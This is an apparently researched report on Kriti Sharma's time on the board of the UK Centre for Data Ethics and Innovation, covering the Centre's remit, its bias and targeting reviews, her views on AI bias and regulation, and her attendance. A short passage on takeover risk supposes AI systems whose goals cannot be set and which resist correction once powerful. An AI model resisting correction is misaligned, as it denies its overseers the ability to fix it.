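# Kriti Sharma on the board of the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

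## What was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and what was it asked to do?

Kriti Sharma, then vice-president of artificial intelligence (AI) at the software company Sage, joined the first board of the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in November 2018. The Centre advised the government on data and AI. Its remit, small budget and lack of legal powers limited what its board members could achieve.

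### Origins and terms of reference

The Chancellor of the Exchequer announced the Centre in the Autumn 2017 Budget, according to SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response* (2018), a news report from the Society for Computers and Law. The idea also came from Parliament, where the Labour peer Lord Stevenson and his colleagues had proposed such a body in amendments to the Data Protection Bill. Stevenson (2018), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, told the House of Lords that their model was the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, an independent regulator that licenses fertility clinics and embryo research. The amendments fell outside the scope of the Bill, and the body that ministers later created had no licensing or enforcement role.

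The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) consulted on its plans for 12 weeks from June 2018. It received 104 responses, according to *Government publishes response to its consultation on the creation of a Centre*, a briefing by the law firm Wiggin. Most respondents came from organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Sharma's employer, Sage, and they generally welcomed the proposal. Some businesses complained that the plans focused too much on ethics and neglected innovation. Charities and academics feared that a body with close links to industry would struggle to challenge unethical practice. Others said the field was crowded. The government was also setting up an Office for AI and an AI Council to carry out its industrial plan for the technology.

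DCMS replied on 20 November 2018, the day on which it also announced the board. The terms of reference are in DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), and they gave the Centre three tasks:

- to find gaps in governance, by commissioning research, reviewing existing regulation, consulting the public and watching for new technologies
- to set out good practice, including standards, codes of conduct and ethical ways of sharing data
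- to advise government on changes to policy and law, and to give regulators expert support.

DCMS required the Centre's advice to be independent, impartial and proportionate, but also to take account of the economy, including the UK's appeal to investors in data-driven technology. The department thought ethics and innovation supported each other, but accepted that they could conflict, particularly over data sharing. It left the Centre to find solutions by bringing the different interests together. DCMS rejected a suggestion that the Centre run large public education campaigns because it thought other organisations could do this better.

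### An adviser without powers

The Centre's chair was Roger Taylor, founder of the healthcare data firm Dr Foster. He gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 5 February 2019, in a hearing transcribed as *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019). Darren Jones, a member of the committee, asked what powers the Centre would have if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate. Taylor answered that it had none, apart from the freedom to make the refusal public. The Centre could not write binding rules, fine a company or order anyone to hand over data.

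Taylor wanted to see how much the Centre could do through goodwill before he asked for more. He told the committee that police forces and other organisations had not resisted so far, but that it was early days. Jones, however, described a case in which academics had set out to review a police force's use of predictive software, and almost everything in the documents they received was blacked out because the suppliers pleaded commercial sensitivity. Taylor agreed that the Centre would have to work with regulators that can demand information, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

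Board members faced the same difficulty within months. In June 2019 they discussed a draft paper on smart speakers that needed some facts only the manufacturers could provide. According to the *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* for that meeting, the paper could serve as an example of why the Centre needed powers to obtain information.

The Centre had £2.5 million for the 12 months after the hearing, and Taylor conceded that it would need a larger budget to do everything the public might reasonably expect of it. He also warned regulators not to expect a "hit team" that would sort out their AI problems.

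### The first projects: bias and online targeting

Algorithmic bias means systematic and unfair differences in how automated or computer-aided decisions treat people or groups. For example, a program that sorts job applications might learn from an employer's past hiring decisions to rank women below men with the same qualifications. Data governance means the laws, rules and practices that determine who may collect, share and use data, and who is responsible for it. When a patient moves to a new hospital, for instance, they determine whether the doctors there can see the old records, whether a university researcher can have them too, and who is responsible if they leak.

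In the October 2018 Budget, the government commissioned two reviews from the Centre, one of bias in algorithmic decisions and one of online targeting. The Centre's two-year strategy, published in March 2019, listed four sectors that the bias review would probably cover: financial services, local government, recruitment, and crime and justice (CDEI, 2019). Decisions in these sectors greatly affect people's lives, and the Centre thought that algorithms could either worsen existing bias in them or help to reduce it. It planned to finish the review by March 2020 and published it in November 2020.

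The targeting review, CDEI's *Online targeting* (2020), came out first, in February. It covers personalised advertising and recommendation systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees. These systems track how a person responds to content and compare the responses with those of similar people to predict what the person will find engaging. The reaction to each new item then feeds into the next prediction.

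The Centre used the polling company Ipsos MORI to gather evidence on public attitudes. On its summary page, CDEI describes two days of discussion with 147 people across seven locations in Great Britain, followed by online surveys of about 2,200 adults. People liked the convenience of targeting, and most did not want it stopped. They became more concerned as they learned how widespread and sophisticated it was, especially when they thought about vulnerable people. They also wanted more control over what they saw.

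The Centre also examined the powers of eight regulators. It concluded that neither existing law nor self-regulation by the platforms could meet the public's expectations of accountability. It said the evidence was contested on critics' claims that targeting erodes personal autonomy, undermines democracy and increases discrimination, and noted that the platforms hold much of that evidence.

This explains why the recommendations focus so heavily on access to information. The Centre proposed no specific restrictions on targeting. It asked ministers to give their planned online harms regulator powers of a kind the Centre itself lacked, so that the regulator could enforce a code of practice and make platforms open their data to independent experts. Platforms would also have to keep public archives of adverts for politics, jobs, credit, housing and age-restricted products. The Centre supported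 "data intermediaries" as well, third parties that would represent users' interests across several services.

### Data sharing and data trusts

In April 2019 the board approved another project, on ethical data sharing. According to CDEI's minutes of that meeting, the project aimed to increase such sharing without jeopardising the rights and wishes of the public. The project's first publication, CDEI's *Addressing trust in public sector data use* (2020), is about personal data that public bodies already hold.

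These data were hard to share, partly because departments used different technical standards and security rules. Many were unsure what the law allowed and paid for new legal advice on each project. Some had to wait for legislation to change, and CDEI's minutes of September 2019 give HM Revenue and Customs as an example. Departments also had little incentive to share, since the one that shares data bears the cost and the risk while another may get the benefit. The Centre suggested compensating departments for the expense.

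But it put more weight on public trust. In the surveys it cited, between 40 and 60 per cent of people believed that the government's use of data did not serve their interests. Public bodies were still sharing a good deal of data with little public awareness, and officials tended to communicate about it to limit bad reactions. The Centre called this "tenuous trust". It argued that people broadly understand the bargain between citizen and state over taxes and public spending, and that they need a similar one over data. The report is better at describing the problem than at offering solutions. Its main proposals were for more work on giving citizens greater control over their records and on defining when public bodies may share data without individual consent.

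Data trusts were a separate project led by the Office for AI, a joint unit of DCMS and the business department. A data trust is meant to let two or more organisations share data safely and fairly for a common purpose. *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*, the UK government press release that announced Sharma and her colleagues, gives the example of a council sharing its food recycling data with a start-up. The Office for AI was working on the idea with the Open Data Institute, which promotes the open and ethical use of data. Sir Nigel Shadbolt described the institute's work at the board's first meeting. CDEI's minutes of 10 December 2018 list the three pilots under consideration, on urban data held by local authorities, plastics, and the illegal wildlife trade.

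The Centre's role in the pilots was to advise on their ethics and governance. Its own data-sharing project covered the broader question of when the public would accept public bodies sharing personal data with each other. The targeting review was about what companies do with data once they have it.

### Dependence on DCMS

The Centre was an advisory committee of DCMS, not a separate legal entity. The department staffed it with civil servants and funded it through the departmental budget, and a framework agreement set out how the two would work together. Taylor told MPs that at the start of each year the Centre would send the Secretary of State a proposed programme of work, which the board had signed off, and the two sides would discuss and agree it. He said the Secretary of State could later ask the Centre to take up another subject, and the Centre would consider whether it could do anything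 useful.

The board considered the draft agreement on 31 January 2019. According to CDEI's minutes, members were broadly content but objected to giving ministers six months to reply to a recommendation. They thought this longer than usual, comparing it with the three months they understood the government had to answer a parliamentary select committee, and asked the Centre's staff to see whether DCMS would accept three. DCMS had presented the six-month limit as an improvement on its original plans, made in response to people who wanted swift answers. It seems to have kept that limit, as the Centre still gave six months as the government's commitment when it published the targeting review a year later.

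Members also wanted a statutory footing, meaning that an Act of Parliament would establish the Centre and set out its powers. The government had only promised to legislate after a trial period, but some press reports at the launch wrongly implied that the Centre already had a statutory footing. SCL, for instance, described it as "on a statutory footing" but purely advisory. The board's minutes over the next two years record its efforts to hold ministers to their promise.

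In April 2019 members saw the coming Online Harms Bill as a possible way to put the Centre on a statutory footing. By July they had decided it was better to move early, given the urgency of the issues, and told a DCMS official. According to CDEI's minutes of that meeting, she replied that the department would need a detailed proposal on the Centre's remit, responsibility and powers. In September members discussed what a mix of primary and secondary legislation might achieve. CDEI's minutes of January 2021 show no progress on the substance, with some members still arguing for a statutory body, perhaps answerable to Parliament, while outside consultants drew up options for the Centre's future.

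### Independence or closeness

Lord Stevenson warned the Lords at the outset that the government would be judging the Centre's success while it was still a departmental committee, even though the benefit of such a body lay in its independence and long-term view. Taylor told MPs that a statutory footing would not make "the blindest bit of difference" in practice, because the board would act independently anyway, and that he would criticise ministers if they failed to act on a recommendation. He agreed that the law should secure the Centre's independence in the long run, but said that until then it depended on how individual members behaved.

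The Centre had reason to stay close to government. It had no power to compel anyone, so it needed people in office to listen, and its strategy described it as an "independent but close adviser". This closeness was useful in the targeting review. DCMS was working on online harms policy while the Centre prepared its recommendations on the subject, so the advice could inform a bill and reach officials nearby. Members made a similar argument in January 2021, when they urged the Secretary of State, Oliver Dowden, to keep funding the Centre, partly because its staff could quietly test new policy ideas.

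But this kind of closeness lasts only as long as ministers want it. The Centre was not established by an Act of Parliament, so ministers could change its purpose without a parliamentary vote, as they did in 2021.

### The Centre after 2021

In a written statement on 10 September 2021, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, the media and data minister John Whittingdale (2021) gave the Centre the primary role of putting the government's data and AI policy into practice. He considered its existing status adequate for that work and had no plans to put it on a statutory footing "at this time". He also ended the requirement for it to report to Parliament separately from DCMS and appointed a new advisory board, which included several members of the old one.

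The Centre's leadership welcomed the new role. CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021) argues that the task in 2018 had been to develop principles, and that organisations now needed help applying them. By then the Centre was working with Police Scotland on the governance of police technology and with the Ministry of Defence on ethical principles for AI. This practical work was probably useful to the partners, but it was quite different from the independent scrutiny that Stevenson had wanted.

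The advisory board closed on 9 September 2023, according to the official notice on CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019), the web page that holds the board's minutes. One departing member, the law professor Marion Oswald, wrote in CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) that she looked forward to the Centre "retaining its distinct identity". By February 2024 the Centre belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government had created in 2023. That month, less than five months after the board closed, the department renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. DSIT's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* refers to it as a directorate. The minister Ian Murray (2025) confirmed to Parliament, in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, that the remit had stayed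 the same.

In January 2025 DSIT broke up the unit. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) reports that work on responsible AI and data in the public sector went to the Government Digital Service, work on AI assurance (ways of checking that systems do what their makers claim) went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the public attitudes team joined the department's digital inclusion staff.

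The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT in July 2026 and divided its functions among other departments. AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office, according to *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet from that month. The fact sheet does not specify what would happen to the assurance work or the public attitudes team. The Government Digital Service moved to DCMS, so the Centre's old work on responsible AI in the public sector is back in the department where it began, unless ministers have since separated it from the Service.

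## Why was Sharma appointed, and what did she say she wanted?

DCMS recruited the Centre's first board through an open competition in the summer of 2018. Jeremy Wright, the Digital Secretary, announced the eleven members on 20 November, with Roger Taylor as their chair. Their two-year terms began on 26 November, although Dame Glenys Stacey, the chief inspector of probation, did not join until February 2019.

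The UK government announcement summarised each member's credentials in a line or two but gave no reasons for choosing them. Sharma's entry listed her job at Sage, her place on the 2017 Forbes "30 Under 30" list for technology and her selection as a United Nations Young Leader. The best clue to why Wright picked her is the mix of people his department wanted. In September 2018 its most senior civil servant, Sue Owen, had described a board of lawyers, philosophers, data scientists, religious leaders and economists, according to Computer Weekly's *Jeremy Wright announces Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation board* (2018).

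The final list was similar. It included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Bishop Steven Croft of Oxford, the fertility scientist Robert Winston, the Cambridge machine learning researcher Adrian Weller, and Dame Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of the communications regulator Ofcom. Edwina Dunn, who founded the customer data firm Dunnhumby, and Richard Sargeant, chief commercial officer of ASI Data Science, had made careers in commercial data. Sharma was the only member whose listed job was to run AI development at a large software company. She knew from her own work what a product team could do about bias and what it would cost. But her employer, Sage, also had an interest in the outcome, since it sold AI products and might have to follow any rules the Centre recommended.

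Sage makes accounting and payroll software for small and medium-sized businesses. Sharma led its work on AI, including Pegg, a chatbot that lets business owners record expenses by sending messages. In 2018 she also founded AI for Good, a social enterprise. Its first well-known product was rAInbow, a chatbot that helps people recognise the early signs of domestic abuse. AI for Good launched rAInbow in South Africa in the month Sharma joined the board.

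Two of Sharma's new colleagues on the board, Croft and Baroness Rock, had already heard her views. They sat on the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which questioned her and witnesses from the software companies IBM and SAP on 7 November 2017. The transcript is in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. Croft told her that he liked Sage's ethical principles, partly because there were only five. There is no evidence that he or Rock had any part in her appointment.

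### Her statement on joining the board

Sharma said in the government's press release that "augmenting human skills with ethically designed, data driven technology" could help business to thrive, and that it would save people time and make them more productive. She expected the Centre to support "ethical innovation" and help make the UK a world leader in developing AI. She did not mention bias, although the government confirmed in the same press release that the Centre would investigate it.

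This omission is weak evidence about her priorities, because her statement was only four sentences long and the government published it to promote a launch. Wright and Taylor also spoke about public benefit and innovation in their quotations without mentioning bias.

However, the emphasis on productivity seems to have been sincere. Sharma had begun her Lords evidence with it a year earlier. She said that 55 per cent of small businesses still relied on pen and paper, spreadsheets and scattered records, and that Sage's research had found businesses spending 120 days a year on administration. She put the potential gain to the economy at £34 billion. At the end of the session, the chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, asked each witness for a single recommendation. Andrew de Rozairo of SAP chose wider adoption of AI by business. Sharma replied that he had taken hers, and asked for a better school curriculum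 in technology. Bias was one of several things she cared about, but she did not choose it as her recommendation.

### What she said about bias

Sharma made her main arguments about bias before she joined the board. In June 2017 she presented Sage's "Ethics of Code" to customers in Toronto, and the company set out its five principles in *Sage shares core principles for designing AI for business* (2017):

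- AI should reflect the diversity of its users, so developers must filter bias and stereotypes out of the data it learns from.
- AI must be accountable for its decisions, and so must the people who use it.
- Developers should reward AI for "showing its workings".
- AI should level the playing field, for example through voice technology for people with poor sight, dyslexia or limited mobility.
- AI will replace some jobs, but it must also create new ones, and people will need training for them.

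In the article *AI*, on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Sage credited Sharma with developing the code. She also set out the principles under her own name in *Five core principles for developing AI for business*, published in December 2017.

Some of the principles are vague. The third sounds like a demand for AI that can explain its decisions, but Sage's description of it is mostly about reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it for good results. Sage proposed to reward a system for acting in line with human values as well. It did not say how to measure those values, or how such rewards would reveal the system's reasoning. Sage also boasted that its own product, Pegg, had "100% compliance" with the code, which Sage itself had written.

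In the Lords, Baroness Grender pressed the witnesses on this kind of weakness, telling them that guidelines felt "a little passive" and asking for specific proposals. Sharma answered that algorithms were already deciding who gets hired, fired and promoted, and were learning from historical biases. She used three remedies in her own work. She built varied datasets, and she searched finished systems for bias because developers get no warning that a program is biased. She also avoided giving software a gender, because she objected to "servile female assistants" that turn lights on and off while the AI for bankers and lawyers has a male personality.

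She then added a fourth problem, elitism. People like her, with computer science degrees, dominated the field, and she wanted to bring in young people who might never go to university. She also asked the government to fund research on detecting bias, through bodies such as Innovate UK that already paid for work on robotics and automation.

Sharma thought that software could also help correct human prejudice. "Humans are biased; machines are not, unless we train them to be," she told the committee. A program that checks performance reviews, for example, could detect when a manager treats one group of employees differently and prompt the manager to reconsider.

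Clement-Jones pointed out that the problem could be subtler. As he understood it, IBM's cancer software, Watson Oncology, had learned from the records of an American hospital, so its advice might suit patients there and fail patients elsewhere. This could happen without anyone being prejudiced, so a team that looks only for prejudice in its data could miss it. More varied data would still help, so the example supports Sharma's first remedy.

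Sharma took her case to a much larger audience in a 2018 talk at TEDxWarwick, a student-run conference. In *Can Robots Create a Fairer World?*, a transcript of the talk, she gives the example of a hiring program that has learned to screen out women. She also imagines a child doing schoolwork who searches for pictures of a CEO and sees mostly men, searches for a personal assistant and sees mostly women, and then gives orders to a female voice assistant. Her remedies were to become aware of bias in people and machines, have diverse teams build the technology, and give AI "diverse experiences to learn from". To support the point about teams, she described having her ability questioned as a woman in technology. Her experience is good evidence of how the industry treated women, but it does not show how much a more diverse team reduces bias in the finished product.

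Silicon Republic's *The next wave of AI will solve deep social challenges* (2019) reports that the talk had more than a million views in its first week. It dates the talk to March 2019, which is probably when TED put it online.

### What she said as a board member

Sharma's arguments changed little after she joined the board, though she paid more attention to how people use AI. In early 2019, she told UN News that AI tools are only as good as the people who create them, and she warned against assuming that the tools are free from prejudice. Conor Lennon summarises the interview in *Human error far more dangerous than Artificial Intelligence*.

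She gave more detail in a September 2019 interview with the think tank Chatham House, *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for Everyone* (Jefferson and Sharma, 2019). She again recommended checking where data comes from and involving people from different communities, and she wanted anthropologists, ethicists and lawyers to work alongside engineers. She also recommended considering what people do with a system's results and whether they should let it make decisions without human judgement. As an example, she described an AI for Good project on sexual and reproductive health in India. The team had built in a lot of human involvement because the subject was so sensitive, although she noted that human health providers could also be biased.

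In the same interview, she said she wanted fair pay and safe conditions for people who spend their days labelling hate speech so that algorithms can learn to detect it. She also described a mistake in one of her own projects. Her team had automated the routine tasks that made up 80 per cent of some employees' work, expecting them to enjoy having more time for interesting problems. Instead, the employees had to do difficult, intense work all day. She wondered whether people in that position should get higher pay, more breaks or different training. This is one of her more useful points, because a review of whether an algorithm treats people fairly could easily overlook it.

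### Accountability and regulation

Sharma's views on regulation changed more. When Croft asked her in 2017 which body should regulate the ethics of AI, she answered, "I would not even call it regulation." She compared what she wanted to a company's social media policy, with senior executives responsible for it. She agreed when Clement-Jones suggested a "comply or explain" model, in which a company either follows a code or says publicly why it has not. The government's role would be to help companies combine their separate codes into one checklist and bring it to their boards' attention.

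She also agreed with de Rozairo that AI did not need its own regulator, because its uses in health, finance and tax were so different. But she worried that ethical practice depended on volunteers in companies, and she wanted it to become normal everywhere. Her plan for a shared checklist was close to one of the Centre's later tasks, setting out good practice.

In her evidence on data governance, Sharma said that a researcher or start-up that wanted a company's data often had to find a sympathetic person inside it. She thought that every organisation holding data should publish the steps for requesting access. She did not want companies to open all their data, since Sage, for instance, processed payments data that many partners could not lawfully handle. She praised the idea of data trusts and said that researchers should publish the datasets behind their papers so that others could check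 the results.

On 27 November 2018, the day after her term began, Sharma gave a talk at the London School of Economics. According to a report by Nicole Darabian, a master's student there, Sharma called the Centre a good step towards ethical governance of AI across the country. She now wanted a new model of "evolutionary regulation" that could keep up with the technology. The report is the clearest record of what she hoped for at the start of her term, but it is secondhand and does not explain how such regulation would work or who would enforce it.

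According to Darabian, Sharma also said that developers should not build algorithms that cannot be explained. Taken literally, this would rule out a lot of useful software. In the session where Sharma gave evidence to the Lords, James Luke of IBM had said that nobody could yet explain why a neural network classified an image as it did. He thought engineers should make the system as a whole explain its decisions, even if some of its parts could not.

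Sharma went further in a later New Statesman interview, *The Policy Ask with Kriti Sharma*, when she was a senior executive at Thomson Reuters. She praised the EU's AI Act, which puts stricter rules on riskier uses of AI, and called for a "globally aligned, cross-industry regulatory framework". She also suggested a law to make clear when people are dealing with a machine, an idea she had offered in 2017 as a design principle for companies to adopt.

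### Present harms and the fear of a takeover

Sharma began her TEDx talk with messages from friends who were frightened of a robot takeover. She told the audience that AI posed "a more pressing danger, a bigger risk" that people had to deal with first. She meant biased decisions about jobs, loans and insurance.

The claim that bias is more pressing is easy to defend, since the people it harms already exist and developers can help them now. Whether it is also the bigger risk depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI and how bad that would be. Sharma was optimistic because she believed that AI is "entirely within our control" and that people decide what it learns.

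The strongest reply is that this assumes what is in dispute. People who worry about a takeover think developers may build systems whose goals they cannot reliably set, and which they cannot correct once the systems are powerful enough to resist. Bias is a mild example of the same difficulty, because the developers of a hiring program do not usually intend it to reject women. A catastrophe might also be impossible to reverse, so even a fairly small chance of one would justify working to prevent it before anyone has been harmed. Bias is no less important for this, but it is a good reason to work on the risk of a takeover without waiting until bias is fixed.

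Sharma has not really answered this argument. In the New Statesman interview she gave no reason to think the larger risks are unlikely. She said it pained her to see the debate "skewed towards existential risks and fear-mongering", and that people should focus on "the real challenges we face today". She wanted AI to benefit underserved communities without creating more inequality.

In July 2025 Sharma became chief executive of Nexus Black, part of the business software company IFS. IFS (2025) said her appointment would speed up its development of "agentic" AI for industrial customers, meaning systems that can carry out tasks with limited supervision. Her public work there has focused on industrial AI and the future of work, and it is unclear whether she still ranks the risks as she did in 2018.

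## What do the records show that she did on the board?

The main evidence is the minutes that the Centre's staff wrote after each board meeting. In 16 sets from December 2018 to May 2021, the staff attributed an action to Sharma by name only twice. They wrote that she and Richard Sargeant congratulated the bias review team in January 2019, and that she had attended the AI Council's first meeting by September 2019. The other evidence about her comes from attendance lists and the board's decision about who would guide the bias review.

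### How the board made decisions

The board settled its working rules at its first meeting, which Sharma joined by phone. According to CDEI's minutes of 10 December 2018, two thirds of the members made a quorum, and a simple majority of the quorum could approve a decision. The board had 12 members, including Taylor, so five votes could be enough. All members were then supposed to support the decision, even if they had argued against it. A member who wanted to express a different view publicly in another capacity was supposed to tell the chair or the secretariat in advance.

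The board published its agendas and minutes but kept its papers closed so that staff could give candid advice and share sensitive information. Staff made an audio recording to help them write the minutes and were to destroy it afterwards. Members agreed to hold a structured open session at about two meetings a year, but the later minutes don't mention one.

These are fairly ordinary rules for a committee, but they make it hard to trace any one member's influence. Nobody outside can compare the closed drafts with the published reports to see what a member changed. The minutes never give a vote count or name a member who disagreed with a decision, and they present most discussions as points that "the Board" made. CDEI's minutes of the June 2019 meeting, for example, record that an unnamed board member asked whether the Centre planned to work with the new AI Council. Sharma and Patricia Hodgson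 were both at the meeting and had joined that council a month earlier, but any member there could have asked the question.

Staff sometimes named speakers. According to CDEI, Adrian Weller asked in March 2019 how multidisciplinary the literature reviews were and who was carrying them out. According to CDEI's January 2020 minutes, Hodgson commented on the tone of the Centre's work. Sharma is named less often than they are, but this is weak evidence that she spoke less, because staff named speakers so irregularly.

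Members also did much of their work outside board meetings. Taylor agreed with each of them which projects they would join, and he offered them individual meetings about the Centre's strategy. The published minutes do not cover those conversations.

### The steering group for the bias review

The strongest evidence of Sharma's role is in CDEI's minutes of 31 January 2019, which list her and Sargeant on the steering group for the bias review, with Weller as a secondary member. The group was to meet in early February and then every six weeks. The targeting review had a steering group of four, so Sharma had a larger share of the responsibility than most members who guided a review.

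At the same meeting, the board suggested that the bias review might look at how banks and public bodies buy technology from suppliers. Someone asked whether to add healthcare to the list of sectors. Members also asked how the Centre would get access to the data and algorithms it needed, and were told it would find partner organisations in each sector. Sharma was present throughout, but the only contribution recorded for her in the minutes is the congratulations.

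According to CDEI, the board agreed in March 2019 that the steering groups would have no formal power over spending. The board itself approved the reviews for publication. Sharma and Sargeant could advise the staff researching and writing the review but could not commission work on their own authority.

It is less clear what the advice consisted of. The best comparison is with the steering group for the AI Barometer, the Centre's study of the risks and opportunities of AI in several sectors. According to CDEI, that group wanted the slides divided up better, the survey results displayed more prominently and more analysis across sectors in January 2020. The bias group may have given similar editorial advice or gone further into the substance. If it kept to its timetable, it met about ten times between February 2019 and March 2020, when the review was originally due. The board's minutes do not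 confirm that these meetings took place or who attended.

### Attendance at board meetings

The board met 18 times during Sharma's membership.

| Sharma's attendance | Board meetings |
|---|---|
| Present (9) | 10 December 2018 (by phone); 31 January, 12 June, 18 July and 12 September 2019; 24 September and 26 November 2020; 27 January and 20 May 2021 |
| Absent (6) | 6 March and 17 April 2019; 23 January, 19 March, 30 April and 27 May 2020 |
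| Unclear (1) | 12 December 2019 |
| Not known (2) | October 2019; one meeting between June and September 2020 |

It is unclear whether Sharma attended the ninth meeting. CDEI's minutes mention apologies and list Sharma and Weller last among the members, which may mean that those two sent them. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2019) listed her on the agenda as due to attend, but agendas are a poor guide to attendance. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021) left her off the agenda for the January 2021 meeting, while CDEI's minutes of that meeting list her as present.

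The attendance records for the end of her term may also be unreliable. The lists for the last three meetings name the same eleven people in the same order and include no apologies. The board was meeting by video by then, so everyone may have attended, but staff could also have reused a list of members.

Sharma missed six of the 16 meetings. None of her colleagues clearly missed more than four, and Taylor, Hodgson and Bishop Croft seem to have missed none. Four of her absences came in a row, between January and May 2020. The minutes give no reason for them.

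### What she missed, and what she did not

On 23 January 2020, staff asked the board to agree the structure of the bias review's final report and to comment on its main recommendations. According to CDEI, members discussed recruitment by private companies, possible gaps in the law and the standards that people should expect from the public sector. They wanted the review to recommend practical steps to government.

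On 19 March the board considered the draft's tone, findings and recommendations. It postponed publication because of the pandemic but wanted the review ready to publish at any point, according to CDEI's minutes. Sharma and Sargeant were both absent, so Weller, the secondary member, was the only steering group member present. On 30 April three people from Faculty, an AI company, presented their progress in comparing technical methods for finding and reducing bias. The Centre had hired Faculty through a competition, according to the minutes.

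Sharma missed all three discussions. She had also missed one in April 2019 about how to define fairness. Members discussed whether it should cover social and economic status as well as protected characteristics, the traits on which UK equality law forbids discrimination. CDEI's minutes of that meeting show that Sargeant was away too.

So she did not argue for or against the draft recommendations at the board meetings where members first went through them. She could still have influenced the review through the steering group, which met separately and was the main place for her to do so. In March 2020 the board also arranged to give its final approval by correspondence, which would have let an absent member comment on the text. Her attendance at board meetings is therefore a poor measure of her work on the review.

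She was also at several other meetings where the board discussed the review. In June 2019 the board discussed its plans for an interim report and how the work on policing fitted into the wider justice system. In July it approved the interim reports on both reviews for publication, and according to CDEI, Taylor thanked members for their input throughout the process. In September the board heard about a planned framework for police forces that use data analytics.

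She was also listed as present on 24 September 2020, when members discussed the final review's main messages and agreed to publish it as soon as possible. They wanted to make clear that a technology is not fair or ethical just because it is unbiased. According to CDEI, they also decided that the whole board would write the preface. Sharma may have contributed, but we can't tell from a joint preface which member wrote what.

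The board met again on 26 November, the day before the review came out. CDEI's minutes record staff mentioning a role for Weller in the publicity plan, but no role for Sharma or Sargeant.

### Her seat on the AI Council

Sharma was a full member of the AI Council. The UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council*, a press release of 16 May 2019, lists her among more than 20 experts from business, universities and public bodies. Their job was to help AI grow in the UK and promote its adoption and ethical use. It describes Hodgson as a board member of the Centre but Sharma as the founder of AI for Good, so she seems to have joined in her own right and not as the Centre's representative.

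The first meeting took place on 9 September 2019, and the AI Council (2019) listed Sharma, Hodgson and the minister Matt Warman as attending. The Centre's board discussed the meeting three days later. The board's minutes confirm that both women attended, but do not record what either told the board about it.

Sharma's membership of both bodies could have helped them avoid duplicating each other's work, but there is little sign of whether it did. Taylor, rather than Sharma, had agreed in June 2019 to meet the council's chair to discuss their work. Sharma missed several of the council's meetings. She sent apologies for the meeting on 5 December (AI Council, 2019), and the council did not list her among the members who attended on 9 March (AI Council, 2020). She sent apologies again on 11 June (AI Council, 2020), so she was still a member then. These absences overlap with the gap in her attendance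 at the Centre. The council continued until June 2023, according to the UK government's *AI Council* page, but it is not clear when she left.

### Pay and declared interests

Serving on the Centre's board was a part-time, paid role. *Remuneration information of the CDEI advisory board* gives the pay as £10,800 a year for up to three days' work a month, or £300 a day for a member who worked all the days. These figures date from October 2021 and apply to the board that replaced Sharma's. The Centre had first published pay details two years earlier, while she was a member, and the rate may have been different then.

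If the first board had a similar time commitment, its members had about 36 days a year for all board work, including meetings, steering groups and reading. Sharma could have advised the bias review regularly in that time, but she could not have done much of its research or drafting.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did not publish its register of members' outside interests, *CDEI Advisory Board* (2020), until 1 May 2020, about 17 months after the members' terms began. The board had told staff at its April meeting to publish it. The latest version, from November 2022, covers the later board, so it cannot be used to check Sharma's interests.

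According to the minutes, nobody declared an interest at most of the meetings Sharma attended. In January 2019, Baroness Rock declared her work for a communications firm that the Centre had hired. For September 2020, the minutes record "a number of new interests" but not whose they were. Sharma's job at Sage was public from the day she was appointed, so the missing entry matters mostly for any other interests she had, including any she acquired later.

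### The end of her term

The first board's two-year terms were due to end in November 2020. CDEI's minutes show that Taylor reminded members of this in May 2020 and planned a review meeting with each of them to hear their reflections. But the board was still meeting in January 2021, when the Centre's executive director told members that their terms would end in May. The minutes also show that DCMS was still designing the process for appointing their successors.

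Sharma was listed as present at the board meeting on 20 May 2021, the last that Taylor chaired. Members welcomed the government's draft response to the two reviews and heard that ministers were considering who should be on the next board and what it should do, according to CDEI. Taylor (2021) wrote in *Reflections from Roger Taylor* on 30 June that he was finishing his term that week.

When DCMS replaced the board in September 2021, Edwina Dunn, who had become deputy chair the previous November, took over as interim chair. The new board first met on 27 October. CDEI's minutes list four members of the old board (Dunn, Rock, Sargeant and Weller) and eight newcomers. The four include both of Sharma's colleagues on the bias steering group. Sharma is not on the list, and neither are six others who were at the May meeting, including Taylor, Hodgson and Croft. The minutes do not include a reason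 for her departure.

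## What did the bias review find, and what came of it?

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* on 27 November 2020, eight months later than planned. The Centre found clear evidence that algorithms can produce biased decisions, but was much less sure whether they are more or less biased than people making the same decisions. It made 17 recommendations, ten to government and seven to regulators, and asked for no new law. The recommendation with the clearest result was that public bodies should disclose the algorithms they use. The government now requires its own departments to do this, but not police forces or councils.

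### Scope and evidence

The review covered the four sectors the Centre had planned to study, with crime and justice narrowed to policing. The Centre chose them because they made decisions about many people, were interested in algorithms and had a history of bias. It did not claim that bias was worst in these sectors.

The interim report of July 2019 set out three questions: whether organisations had the data they needed to detect bias, which statistical techniques could find and reduce it, and who should be responsible for checking these systems. The Centre had done most of its research before the summer of 2020, so the final report covers that summer's dispute over exam grades only briefly.

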